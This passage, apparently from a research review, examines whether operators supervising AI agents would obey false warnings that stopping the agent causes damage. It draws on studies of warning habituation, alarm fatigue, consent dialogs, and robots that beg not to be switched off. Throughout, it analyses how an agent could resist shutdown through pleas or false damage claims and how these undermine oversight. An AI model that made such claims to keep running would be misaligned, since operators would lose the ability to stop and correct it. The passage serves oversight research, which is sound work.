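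Inattention also has different consequences with a running agent than with an app or a website. In the experiments, participants had to click to let the risky thing happen, whereas a migration already under way continues unless somebody acts. An operator who overlooks "Row counts do not match" in effect lets it run, while one who overlooks "Do not interrupt: data may be lost" may stop the agent without having considered the risk. Habituation leaves operators to do whatever they would have done without the message, which is usually nothing if they have no other reason to worry. None of these experiments tested whether people obey a message that tells them to leave a system running, so they provide no evidence about learned deference.

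### Warnings that interrupt another task

Even a warning that someone sees for the first time can fail if they are busy. People perform even simple tasks worse when they try to do two at once, an effect psychologists call "dual-task interference". Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, measured how this effect harms people's responses to interruptions, whereas most earlier research had measured the harm to the interrupted work.

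In the first experiment, 24 people learned which permissions a browser extension should not have and then judged warnings in an fMRI scanner. In the first condition, they memorised a seven-digit code, judged a warning, and then picked the code from a list. In the second, they memorised a code but picked it out before the warning appeared. In the third, they had no code to remember. Each participant judged 18 warnings in each condition.

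Participants disregarded 22.9 per cent of the warnings that arrived while they were holding a code in memory, compared with 8.8 per cent of those that arrived just afterwards and 7.4 per cent when they had no code. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Delaying the warning by a few seconds therefore removed nearly all of the interference. In the scans, holding the code reduced activity in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that people use to recall facts. This may explain the interference, since participants whose activity fell more tended to disregard more warnings.

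The second experiment was more realistic. Jenkins and colleagues worked with Google engineers and recruited 856 people online to watch a 30-second video, describe it on another website and copy a confirmation code. Each participant saw a copy of a real Chrome browser message offering to remove unwanted software. It appeared at one of nine moments during the task, and about 95 people saw it at each moment.

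| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for the website to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| When moving to another website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the code | 87% |

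People disregarded warnings less often at every moment tested between tasks than at any moment tested in the middle of one. The difference is far larger than in the scanner, but the two experiments defined disregarding a warning differently. In the scanner, it meant that participants went against their training, while online it meant that they clicked neither of the warning's buttons. Jenkins and colleagues chose the online measure because some people in a pilot had clicked "Dismiss" after deciding that the message might itself be malware. The online figures therefore measure only whether people responded, and some may have clicked without thinking. Mouse movements suggest that many did think. People who responded between tasks moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers interpret as a sign of reading.

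An operator who watches an agent and waits for it to finish is in much the same position as the people who waited for a page to load, and should be fairly likely to respond to a warning. But some operators switch to other work during the run, as Pu and colleagues saw some users do, and an alarm is likely to reach them at a moment when they are less likely to respond. It may also appear outside the window they are looking at, whereas the Chrome message appeared on the page that participants were using.

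Jenkins and colleagues make clear that better timing helps only with messages that can wait. An agent's report that it has finished a table can wait until the operator pauses, but an alarm that customer records are disappearing has to appear immediately, because the agent keeps deleting records while the operator finishes a sentence. The most urgent alarms are therefore the most likely to interrupt the operator's work.

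The participants were paid a dollar for a six-minute task, and the message they saw offered to clean up their browser. An operator responsible for a company's records would probably take an alarm more seriously. But each participant saw the message only once, so they could not have become habituated to it. An operator who has already dismissed many false alarms that day would have to overcome habituation as well as the problem seen in the experiment.

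## Field studies of software warnings and workplace alarms

People who see a warning on their own computer or hear an alarm beside a patient's bed cannot assume, as laboratory participants usually can, that researchers will prevent serious harm. Records from such settings support some of the experimental findings about repetition, but they also show people heeding warnings more often than many security specialists expected.

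### Browser warnings

Specialists have long doubted that users pay attention to security. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this view with records of 25,405,944 warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed between late April and early July 2013. The browsers counted how often people clicked through, dismissing the warning and continuing to the site.

| Warning | Browser | Warnings recorded | Clicked through |
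|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Firefox | 2,163,866 | 7.2% |
| Malware | Chrome | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Firefox | 100,004 | 9.1% |
| Phishing | Chrome | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| Unverified certificate | Firefox | 10,976 | 33.0% |
| Unverified certificate | Chrome | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at every type of warning except Chrome's certificate warning, so the claim that users ignore all warnings is clearly wrong. But that one type made up about two-thirds of the warnings in the study, and at these rates people clicked through roughly half of the total.

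The certificate warnings were also the most likely to be false. They may mean that an attacker has intercepted the connection, or only that the site's owner has misconfigured the site. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false warning. The malware and phishing warnings came from a Google list of dangerous sites with very few mistakes. People therefore behaved roughly as they would if they had learned how reliable each type of warning was.

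Firefox users clicked through certificate warnings less than half as often as Chrome users, partly because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record two warnings and a click-through rate of 50 per cent, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a rate of 90 per cent for the same behaviour. Weinberger and Felt's *A Week to Remember* found four different policies for remembering such decisions among eight major browsers, so a click-through rate is hard to interpret unless you know the browser's policy.

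Chrome also blocked users from some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed, with no option to continue. Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that people could bypass, and they estimate that this difference could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. After Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 per cent, although the redesign did not make the warning more accurate.

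Of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked through 82 per cent of the most common warnings, which were about certificates from issuers the browser did not trust. They clicked through only 57 per cent of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, and took about a second longer to do it. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, which fits the laboratory findings on habituation. But they did not deliberately vary how often the warnings appeared. The difference could also arise because an expired certificate surprises people when the site worked the week before, whereas an untrusted issuer causes a warning on every visit.

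Some users who continued past the warning were evidently still paying attention. Firefox's final dialog had a box, ticked by default, that saved the exception permanently, and users unticked it about a fifth of the time. They may have wanted to see the site once without trusting it in future.

Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users clicked through 35 per cent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 per cent for Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. For Chrome's malware warnings, Windows users clicked through more often than Linux users. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may feel more confident in their computers' security or be more curious about the blocked content. Software engineers who supervise coding agents are probably more like these users than like the average web user.

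Laboratory experiments, such as the one with risky phone apps, may exaggerate how readily people ignore a warning when they have something to lose. In two laboratory studies, between 55 and 80 per cent of participants clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's certificate warning, compared with 33 per cent of users in the field. Nearly half of the participants in one of those studies said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Mozilla changed the wording between the laboratory and field studies, so the setting may not account for the whole difference.

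### Reasons for dismissing a warning

A click-through rate doesn't show whether people were wrong to dismiss a warning. Akhawe and Felt could not identify the false certificate warnings because privacy rules prevented them from collecting information about the sites. Suppose that 5 of every 100 certificate warnings signal a real attack and that users click through 70 of the 100. They might have recognised all five attacks and turned back each time, or they might have clicked at random and exposed themselves to three or four. The browser would record 70 per cent in both cases. A company that logs how often its operators dismiss alarms about an agent will have the same problem unless somebody later checks which alarms were true.

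In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that a person's history with a blocked site strongly influenced how they responded to Chrome's malware warning. Trusting a familiar site can be reasonable and still lead to a mistake. Chrome displayed the warning even when a well-known site had accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, and people who trusted the site might not have believed the warning. An operator who has worked with an agent for months without trouble could discount a monitor's alarm for the same reason.

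Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users for their reasons just after they had responded to a real warning. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the context, and no single failure, such as habituation, was the main obstacle to good decisions. This is evidence against blaming every dismissed warning on habit, but a survey may be a poor way to detect habituation. People who barely noticed a warning can't say much about why they dismissed it, and they may be the least willing to answer questions.

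Browsers also show permission prompts, which are closer to what an agent's operator sees. In *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, Harbach (2024) analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. Users ignored 42.7 per cent of the prompts, dismissed 33.9 per cent, allowed 14.6 per cent and denied 8.8 per cent. They allowed more than 60 per cent of requests for a camera or microphone but only 10 to 20 per cent of those for notifications. In a separate survey of 25,706 users, most gave at least one rational reason for what they had done.

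These people had clearly not fallen into a habit of saying yes. But they could ignore a prompt and keep reading the page, and the website went without the permission. An agent in manual mode waits for an answer, so its operator has to approve the action or find another way to get the work done.

### Consent dialogs and the habit of accepting

Users facing a software licence agreement are in much the same position as that operator, because they can't get the program without accepting. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro examined logs from about 2,500 people installing consumer software and found that the median user spent six seconds on the licence page. If reading the licence takes at least two minutes, no more than 8 per cent of users could have read it in full.

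Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested whether this habit carries over to other decisions. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions that differed in wording and presentation. The more closely the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept. Button labels that made clear the decision was voluntary reduced acceptance. Polite requests also reduced it, although research in social psychology would have predicted an increase. Böhme and Köpsell believe politeness had a slight positive effect, but that the habit of accepting anything that looked like a licence was stronger. More than half of the users answered in under eight seconds, according to a passage from the paper that Sauro quotes.

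Inattention alone explains this result poorly, because people who had merely failed to read the dialog would have had no reason to accept it more often when it looked like a licence. They seem to have learned to accept dialogs that look like licences, a simple form of learned deference acquired over years in which refusing meant they could not use the program.

A button that presents a decision as voluntary also tells people that they are free to refuse, so part of the effect may come from people who read the label and chose to refuse. Böhme and Köpsell tried to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones by looking at how long people took and whether they opened the online help, but these measures are indirect.

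If people respond to damage claims in the same way, an agent's message "Do not interrupt: data may be lost" could make an operator wait partly because it looks like notices they have always obeyed. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment's dialog asked for consent and did not threaten any loss.

Small changes in the layout of cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, can also shift people's answers. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues varied the banners shown to 36,395 visitors to a real website. When the banner only let visitors accept, 50.8 per cent of those on mobile clicked a highlighted "Accept" button, compared with 39.2 per cent when the same word was a plain text link. On desktop computers, the figures were 26.9 and 21.1 per cent.

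Some people who accept all cookies presumably don't mind them, so high acceptance doesn't prove that people acted against their own wishes. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, found in a field experiment that users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not steer them. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, came closer to separating preference from habit by asking people about their choices afterwards. In a classroom experiment with 150 university students, some saw a highlighted button that accepted every use of cookies at once. These students agreed to more uses than the control group, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often when reminded. Researchers could similarly ask operators who have waited for an agent to finish whether they would still have waited if they had checked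 the claim.

In a randomized experiment on cookie settings, Farronato and colleagues found that hiding options behind extra clicks strongly influenced what people chose. Browser records had suggested that extra clicks have little effect. Firefox required three clicks to bypass a certificate warning, but 84 per cent of people who made the first two also made the third. The cookie experiment is stronger evidence on the effect of clicks because it assigned its designs at random. Both results may be right, though, because few people care about cookie settings as much as they care about reaching the site they want. An operator who badly wants an AI agent to finish a migration might click through many confirmations, while one who is unsure whether to stop the agent might give up if the stop control is two menus deep.

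### What people learn from software updates

For many people, the most familiar warning that stopping a machine will cause damage is the notice not to turn off the computer during an update. In *Betrayed By Updates* (2014), Vaniea, Rader and Wash interviewed 37 Windows 7 users without technical training about updates. Many had learned to avoid them. A new version of iTunes, Apple's media player, annoyed several participants by rearranging its controls, and some became wary of later iTunes updates. One participant refused all of them after an update made it impossible to manage an old iPod. Others saw no reason to update a program that still worked, or were irritated by constant requests from Java, which they did not know they needed.

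These people resisted update requests when earlier updates had caused them trouble, even though this could leave them without important security fixes. They had not learned to do whatever a machine's message told them. The difference may be that a bad update gives clear feedback, such as buttons that have moved the next morning, while obeying a damage claim does not.

People also found it hard to tell what the computer was doing. *Out of the Loop* (2014), by Wash, Rader and colleagues, compared users' beliefs about Windows 7 updates with logs from their computers. By default, Windows downloaded updates and installed them at three in the morning, or when the user next turned the computer on. If a restart was necessary, a dialog counted down ten minutes, and the user could postpone the restart but not cancel it. Of the 37 participants, 28 misunderstood some part of this process. Fourteen thought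 that Windows only notified them about updates, when it was installing them.

Some participants were also mistaken about their own behaviour. Twenty-two said they wanted to install updates at a convenient time, but eight of them never did, so Windows installed most of their updates automatically. Six others interrupted their work to install updates quickly. Operators' accounts of how often they question an agent's messages may be just as unreliable, so a company would do better to check its logs.

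Wash and colleagues argue that automation had removed many of the decisions through which people would have learned how updates work. It also often made computers safer. Among participants whose computers did not do what they intended, 12 had computers that were more secure than intended and 9 had computers that were less secure. An agent that rarely needs its operator could also limit what the operator learns. After a hundred migrations that ran without their involvement, the operator may not know which stages are dangerous to interrupt when the next one goes wrong.

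Neither of these studies measured how many people obey a notice not to turn off the computer, though everyday experience makes it plausible that nearly everyone does. The interviews covered whether and when people install updates, and the logs recorded settings and installation times. The maker of an operating system could test compliance by counting forced shutdowns while the notice is on the screen and comparing them with forced shutdowns during equally long waits without a notice. The counts still wouldn't distinguish people who waited because they believed the notice from people who were simply away from the computer.

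Uncertainty might also keep people from acting, whether or not they believe a message. Johnson and colleagues observed seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities responding to security notifications. Some were unsure what would happen next, which led them to hesitate, avoid the notification or look for help. The group is too small to support general conclusions. But an operator who hesitated over a vague claim that stopping an agent would cause damage would leave the agent running, just as if they had obeyed the message.

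### Hospital and air traffic alarms

Nurses and air traffic controllers, who respond to alarms as part of their jobs, can often check whether an alarm is real by looking at the patient or the radar display. Researchers can sometimes check this afterwards too, so records of these alarms are more informative than counts of clicks on software warnings.

Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from hospital monitors over 31 days, from 461 patients in five intensive care units. Most were silent, but 187 per bed per day were audible. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged about 89 per cent of them false.

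For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 210 hours of care in a children's hospital. They classified an alarm as nonactionable if it required no treatment or consultation, even if the measurement was correct. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87 per cent were nonactionable in intensive care and 99 per cent were on an ordinary ward. Nurses took longer to respond when there had been more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

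The slower responses look like the cry-wolf effect, but they might also have been sensible. A nurse who has just checked a restless child several times has good reason to think the next alarm is from another loose sensor. The study didn't assign alarms at random, so it can't separate the effect of lost trust from that of knowing the patient. A slow response also doesn't show that the child was harmed.

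Air traffic control is a clearer exception to the expected pattern. Radar systems warn controllers when two aircraft appear likely to come too close. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 of these alerts alongside the aircraft's flight paths and found that nearly half were false. At centres with a larger share of false alerts, controllers left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. Many controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

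Controllers could do this because they were following the traffic themselves and did not need the alert to discover a conflict. The students Manzey and colleagues tested also coped well with false alarms when they could check them. An operator who sees only the agent's status messages during a database migration has no such independent view. One who also watches the row counts in both databases is closer to the controller's position, and might cope with a monitor that is wrong half the time. But 98 per cent of the alarms in the earlier worked example were false, a rate much closer to the children's ward's than to the control centre's.

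## Experiments with machines that give orders or object to being switched off

Most browser warnings and hospital alarms are meant to make people stop or act. Operators face a harder problem when a message urges them to let a machine continue. The closest experiments use robots and chatbots that direct people to an exit, contradict their judgement or ask them not to press the off switch. Participants complied surprisingly often, but few experiments gave them any reason to think disobeying would cause damage.

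### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had already guided them badly (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). Twenty-six participants first followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. The robot took 13 of them there directly and the other 13 by a roundabout route, on which it entered the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016).

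The participants read a magazine article behind a closed door while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

All 26 people followed the robot, although Robinette had expected those with the bad guide to ignore it. Only 13 people had the bad guide, so as many as one in five might refuse in a larger sample.

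The team then tested less trustworthy robots on a few more volunteers. In some sessions, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet people still followed it in the emergency. They questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes while guiding them out. Even then, some followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

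These participants may not have felt that they were in danger. They gave the staged fire low scores for realism, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. They had been watching the robot, and few had noticed the exit sign. This looks like weak automation bias, since they had not looked at the evidence against the robot. Every version of the experiment included a robot, so it can't show whether as many people would have followed a person or an illuminated arrow.

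In the team's earlier computer simulations, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the time pressure of the staged fire turned the robot into an authority figure. Physical smoke may not be essential, though. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered study, repeated a real-world evacuation in virtual reality. People's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were similar in both settings. But the real-world version was only a drill, so the similarity doesn't show how people would behave in a real fire.

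The simulations also suggest that a message's timing matters. Wagner and colleagues had a robot that had guided people badly apologise, promise to do better or explain its mistake. These messages restored trust when they appeared as people were choosing an exit, but not when they appeared straight after the mistake. An agent's claim that stopping it would cause damage likewise appears just as an operator is deciding whether to stop it, so the operator may trust the claim more than the agent's record justifies.

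Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot that explained its directions, even though the crowd was moving another way. A language model can give reasons for any claim that stopping it would cause damage, whether or not the claim is true.

Participants in all these experiments knew that researchers were studying them. Wagner's slides describe a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which students did not know this, so they can't have been trying to please an experimenter. The students had recently received a security warning, but about 80 per cent opened a secure door for a robot that had an excuse to enter. In later interviews, 15 said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in anyway.

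### Authority or apparent competence

In Stanley Milgram's well-known obedience experiments, participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks on an experimenter's orders. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, describe a later version in which a human experimenter ordered participants to shock a robot instead. Every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in Milgram's corresponding experiment, although they were uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot.

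Presenting a robot as an authority may do little to make people follow its orders. *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which people followed a robot's requests more willingly when the researchers presented it as a peer than as an authority figure.

Faber and colleagues tested whether people would comply with a robot that had no obvious authority. They told 44 students that a study was over and left them waiting for their course credits. A table on wheels then rolled in, carrying a tablet with a request to volunteer to answer 300 questions. Thirty-two picked up the tablet. Students answered more questions when the table was 95 centimetres high than when it was 132 centimetres high, although people tend to comply more with taller people. Some may have suspected that the table was part of the study, since they were in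 a robotics laboratory and the researcher had said they might meet robots there.

These results count against the idea that people follow robots mainly out of respect for authority. If the same is true of software, an operator may find a polite, technical warning that stopping an agent will cause damage as hard to resist as one in capital letters.

### A robot that disagrees at random

People may instead follow a machine because they think it is more competent than they are. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments with simulated drone strikes and 558 participants in total.

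Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each. Four had a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned which answers were correct.

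In the first experiment, 135 people changed their answer 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed and about 1 per cent of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent after a disagreement, little better than guessing. In the second experiment, 423 people online changed their answer in 67 per cent of disagreements.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. In the online experiment, people changed their answer in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. An AI agent's damage claim is usually text too, and this result suggests that a face or voice would add little to its influence.

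The participants had some reason to defer to the robot, given what they believed about it. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.9. Participants changed their answers more often if they thought the robot was more capable than themselves. They were wrong about the robot, but they could not easily have learned this from how often it disagreed with them. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time about 4 times in 12, if their mistakes are unrelated. A robot that answers at random would disagree about 6 times in 12. Few people could notice that difference while trying to remember a flashing symbol.

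An operator with clear evidence of their own might do better. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer after a disagreement had started out 66 per cent confident on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. Faced with a confident claim about damage, an operator may dismiss a vague feeling that a migration is going wrong, but might hold firm if they have a list of missing customer records.

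Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their experiments can't show whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, did compare a robot with a human adviser. Participants often doubted that the robot understood morality, and none described following its advice blindly. People may know less about what sways them than they think, so their written comments are weaker evidence than a record of changed answers. The type of question probably matters too, since people are more likely to trust a machine on a technical question, such as whether a database can survive an interruption, than on a moral one.

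### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learn to distrust a machine that is wrong every time, but only if somebody tells them the right answers.

In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, even if it was false. The first four discussions gave the adviser a good or bad record, and the researchers then measured how often it changed the participant's mind in the fifth.

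The third experiment was the hardest test for the assistant. For the last discussion, the researchers chose the question that each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). Half of the students had a conversation with the assistant, which always argued for the wrong answer. The others saw only a one-line hint that presented the wrong answer as correct. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer.

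| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students were much less likely to believe an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant's record had no significant effect, and an assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation persuaded almost half of the students to give up a correct answer. In the second experiment, where students were unsure of their answers, an assistant that had already given four wrong answers persuaded 89 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent for one that had always been right.

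An operator who obeys damage claims is like the students who got no feedback, so the experiment supports the argument that people learn almost nothing about such claims by obeying them. However, it covered only five short conversations, and students lost nothing by answering wrongly.

The students resisted some of the assistant's false arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with students who got no feedback, it won the argument 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. But students who had resisted false arguments were no more suspicious of the assistant later. Even students who learned from feedback that the assistant was often wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, they thought honest mistakes about as likely as instructions to mislead them.

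Across all conditions, the assistant changed 42 per cent of minds in conversation and 17 per cent with a one-line hint. A fixed notice such as "Do not turn off your computer" resembles the hint, because a reader who questions it gets no reply. An agent can answer an operator's doubts with further reasons, so an operator who questions its claim that stopping it will cause damage may end up more convinced than one who only reads the claim.

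In the fourth experiment, some advisers were people. The language model won over participants in 83 per cent of discussions, and human advisers did so in 65 per cent. The gap may not reflect deference to machines, because participants did not know in advance which kind of adviser they had, and those who took a human adviser for an AI were no more likely to give in than those who recognised a person. The model's messages were about four times as long, and its advantage may have come from better arguments. That would make a false damage claim harder to resist whatever the operator thinks of machines.

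### Robots that ask to stay on

In the experiments described so far, the machine gave directions or advice about something else. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) asked participants to switch off the robot itself. The instruction sheet included an early equivalent of a damage claim, telling participants that switching off the robot would erase its memory and personality forever.

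Each participant played Mastermind, a code-breaking game, for eight minutes with help from a small robot with a cat-like face. Depending on the group, the robot was agreeable or pushy, and its suggestions were clever or poor. An experimenter in another room then told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. The robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed down as the participant turned the dial.

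All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when the robot had been agreeable and clever, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise interpreting the results with great care.

Every participant received the same damage claim, so the experiment cannot show how much faster they would have been without it, or that people ignore such claims. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* quotes Bartneck as saying that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality, but this experiment did not test that. The claim also came from the researchers, who would presumably bear the loss and who asked for the switch-off anyway. An operator might interrupt a database migration just as readily if the database's owner accepted the damage and asked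 them to stop.

Horstmann and colleagues compared people whose robot objected to being switched off with people whose robot did not. Their 85 participants, mostly students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities with it and then answering its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and was polite and businesslike with the others. Afterwards, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they would like to. With about half of them, the robot then said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of staying in the dark.

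Of the 43 people who heard the robot object, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. The objection clearly had an effect, but with so few people, the true share who would leave the robot on after hearing it could be from about a fifth to nearly a half. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike did not significantly affect whether people switched it off.

People who switched off an objecting robot took 14.4 seconds on average to do so if it had been businesslike, and 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty. Without an objection, people took between 4 and 5 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst was confusing from a robot that had shown no feelings before. The times varied so widely that a few very slow people may account for much of the difference. If their explanation is right, though, an agent's first alarming message after an hour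 of dry progress reports could delay an operator simply because the change in tone is confusing.

Before offering the choice, the experimenter also gave something like a status message, saying that the data from the session still had to be saved and that this might take some time. Participants could have worried about interrupting the saving, but 41 of the 42 whose robot did not object tried to switch it off. The experimenter had just told them they could, whereas an operator who reads "Saving, please wait" on an agent's screen usually has no such permission.

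### Pity and the fear of doing damage

The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason.

| Reason | People who gave it |
|---|---|
| They felt sorry for the robot | 8 |
| They did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| They had a free choice | 3 |
| They wondered whether it would continue the interaction | 2 |
| They were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
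| The objection surprised them | 1 |

Most of these decisions came from pity for the robot or respect for its will, and people can feel either without believing that switching it off would damage anything. The two people who feared doing something wrong are the most similar to an operator who believes a warning of damage, but they may only have doubted their own skill, since one wrote that she was not sure how to operate the robot. The robot's objection gave people little reason to expect damage, because it described the robot's fear and not a loss to anyone else.

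The share of people who left the objecting robot on, 30 per cent, is therefore a poor estimate of how many operators would obey a false damage claim. A message that stopping will destroy customer records gives an operator a practical reason to wait, which could easily persuade more people than a robot's plea that it is afraid of the dark. It could also persuade fewer, because an operator can check a claim about a database and may have a manager who expects them to. An agent might combine both appeals, pleading to finish its work and warning of lost data in the same message. A study would then have to ask people what they believed as well as record what they did.

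Some companion apps, which are commercial chatbots people use for company, also pressure users to stay when they say goodbye (De Freitas et al., 2025). Like the robot's plea, this pressure works on the user's feelings. Someone who stays to avoid hurting a chatbot hasn't necessarily accepted any claim about what leaving would do.

People can also attach meaning to the way a machine stops. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch. A researcher then asked them to turn the arm off, supposedly to prevent overheating. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, it folded up slowly before the power went off. In the first group, 17 of 20 described the movement in negative terms such as dying, compared with 3 of 20 in the second.

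The experiment measured how students interpreted the shutdown, not whether they were willing to carry it out. But someone who has watched a machine seem to die might hesitate before stopping it again. Software can give a similar impression if interrupting it fills the screen with red error messages, even when the database has safely undone its changes. The operator could then mistake a harmless stop for a damaging one and remember it as evidence that the agent's warnings were true.

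### What the experimenter asked for

The experimenter may have influenced participants more than the robot did. In the 2007 experiment, participants were told to switch off a begging robot, and all of them did. In Horstmann's experiment, participants had a choice, and 30 per cent of those who heard the robot object left it on. *Popular Science* reports that an observing scientist forced the 2007 participants to switch the robot off. According to the original paper, however, they could have left it on, and the experimenter was in another room and gave no further encouragement. A single instruction may have been enough to make them comply, although the two experiments also used different robots and pleas.

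Horstmann's participants rated the sentence in which the experimenter offered them a choice on a scale from a request to a free choice, and their average answer was near the middle. Some of those who switched the robot off may therefore have thought the experimenter wanted them to. Managers can put similar pressure on operators. An instruction to stop the agent whenever they have doubts could outweigh its objection, but a manager who wants the migration finished by morning could strengthen the objection's effect.

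Őrsi and colleagues (2024), whose work Oberlender and Erel summarise, found that people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely than people with negative attitudes to grant a robot's request not to be turned off. This fits Horstmann's finding that the robot's objection made no significant difference to how long people with very negative attitudes hesitated. People who choose to work with AI agents probably like the technology more than average, so they may be more open to such requests.

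Novelty could have made the robots' pleas more effective. None of Horstmann's participants had switched off a Nao before, and two of those who left it on wondered what it would do next. An operator who hears the same plea every evening might stop noticing it, as people do with repeated security warnings, or might always give in and never learn whether the plea was justified. A single session can't show which happens, and Horstmann and colleagues call for research over longer periods.

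Little was also at stake in these experiments, although some participants thought the robot had something to lose. Leaving it on for a few more minutes did no harm, so a participant who felt even slightly sorry for it had little reason to refuse its request. None of the switch-off experiments made participants choose between two losses, as an operator may have to when an agent warns that stopping it will cause damage.

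Researchers could adapt the 2007 experiment to test directly how people respond when they believe that switching off the robot would damage it. They could tell some participants that switching it off erases its memory, tell others that a backup exists, and say nothing about memory to the rest. The robot could also make mistakes that reduce participants' pay, so that leaving it on costs them money. Asking each participant how likely they thought the damage was would distinguish those who believed the claim from those who only felt sorry for the robot.

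## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have also directly tested how people supervise AI agents and decide what the agents may do. In most of these experiments, people let many harmful actions or mistakes through, often while feeling confident. But the experiments mainly measured whether people approve an action or notice an error, and none gave people a reason to fear that stopping the agent would cause damage.

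### One dangerous command among routine ones

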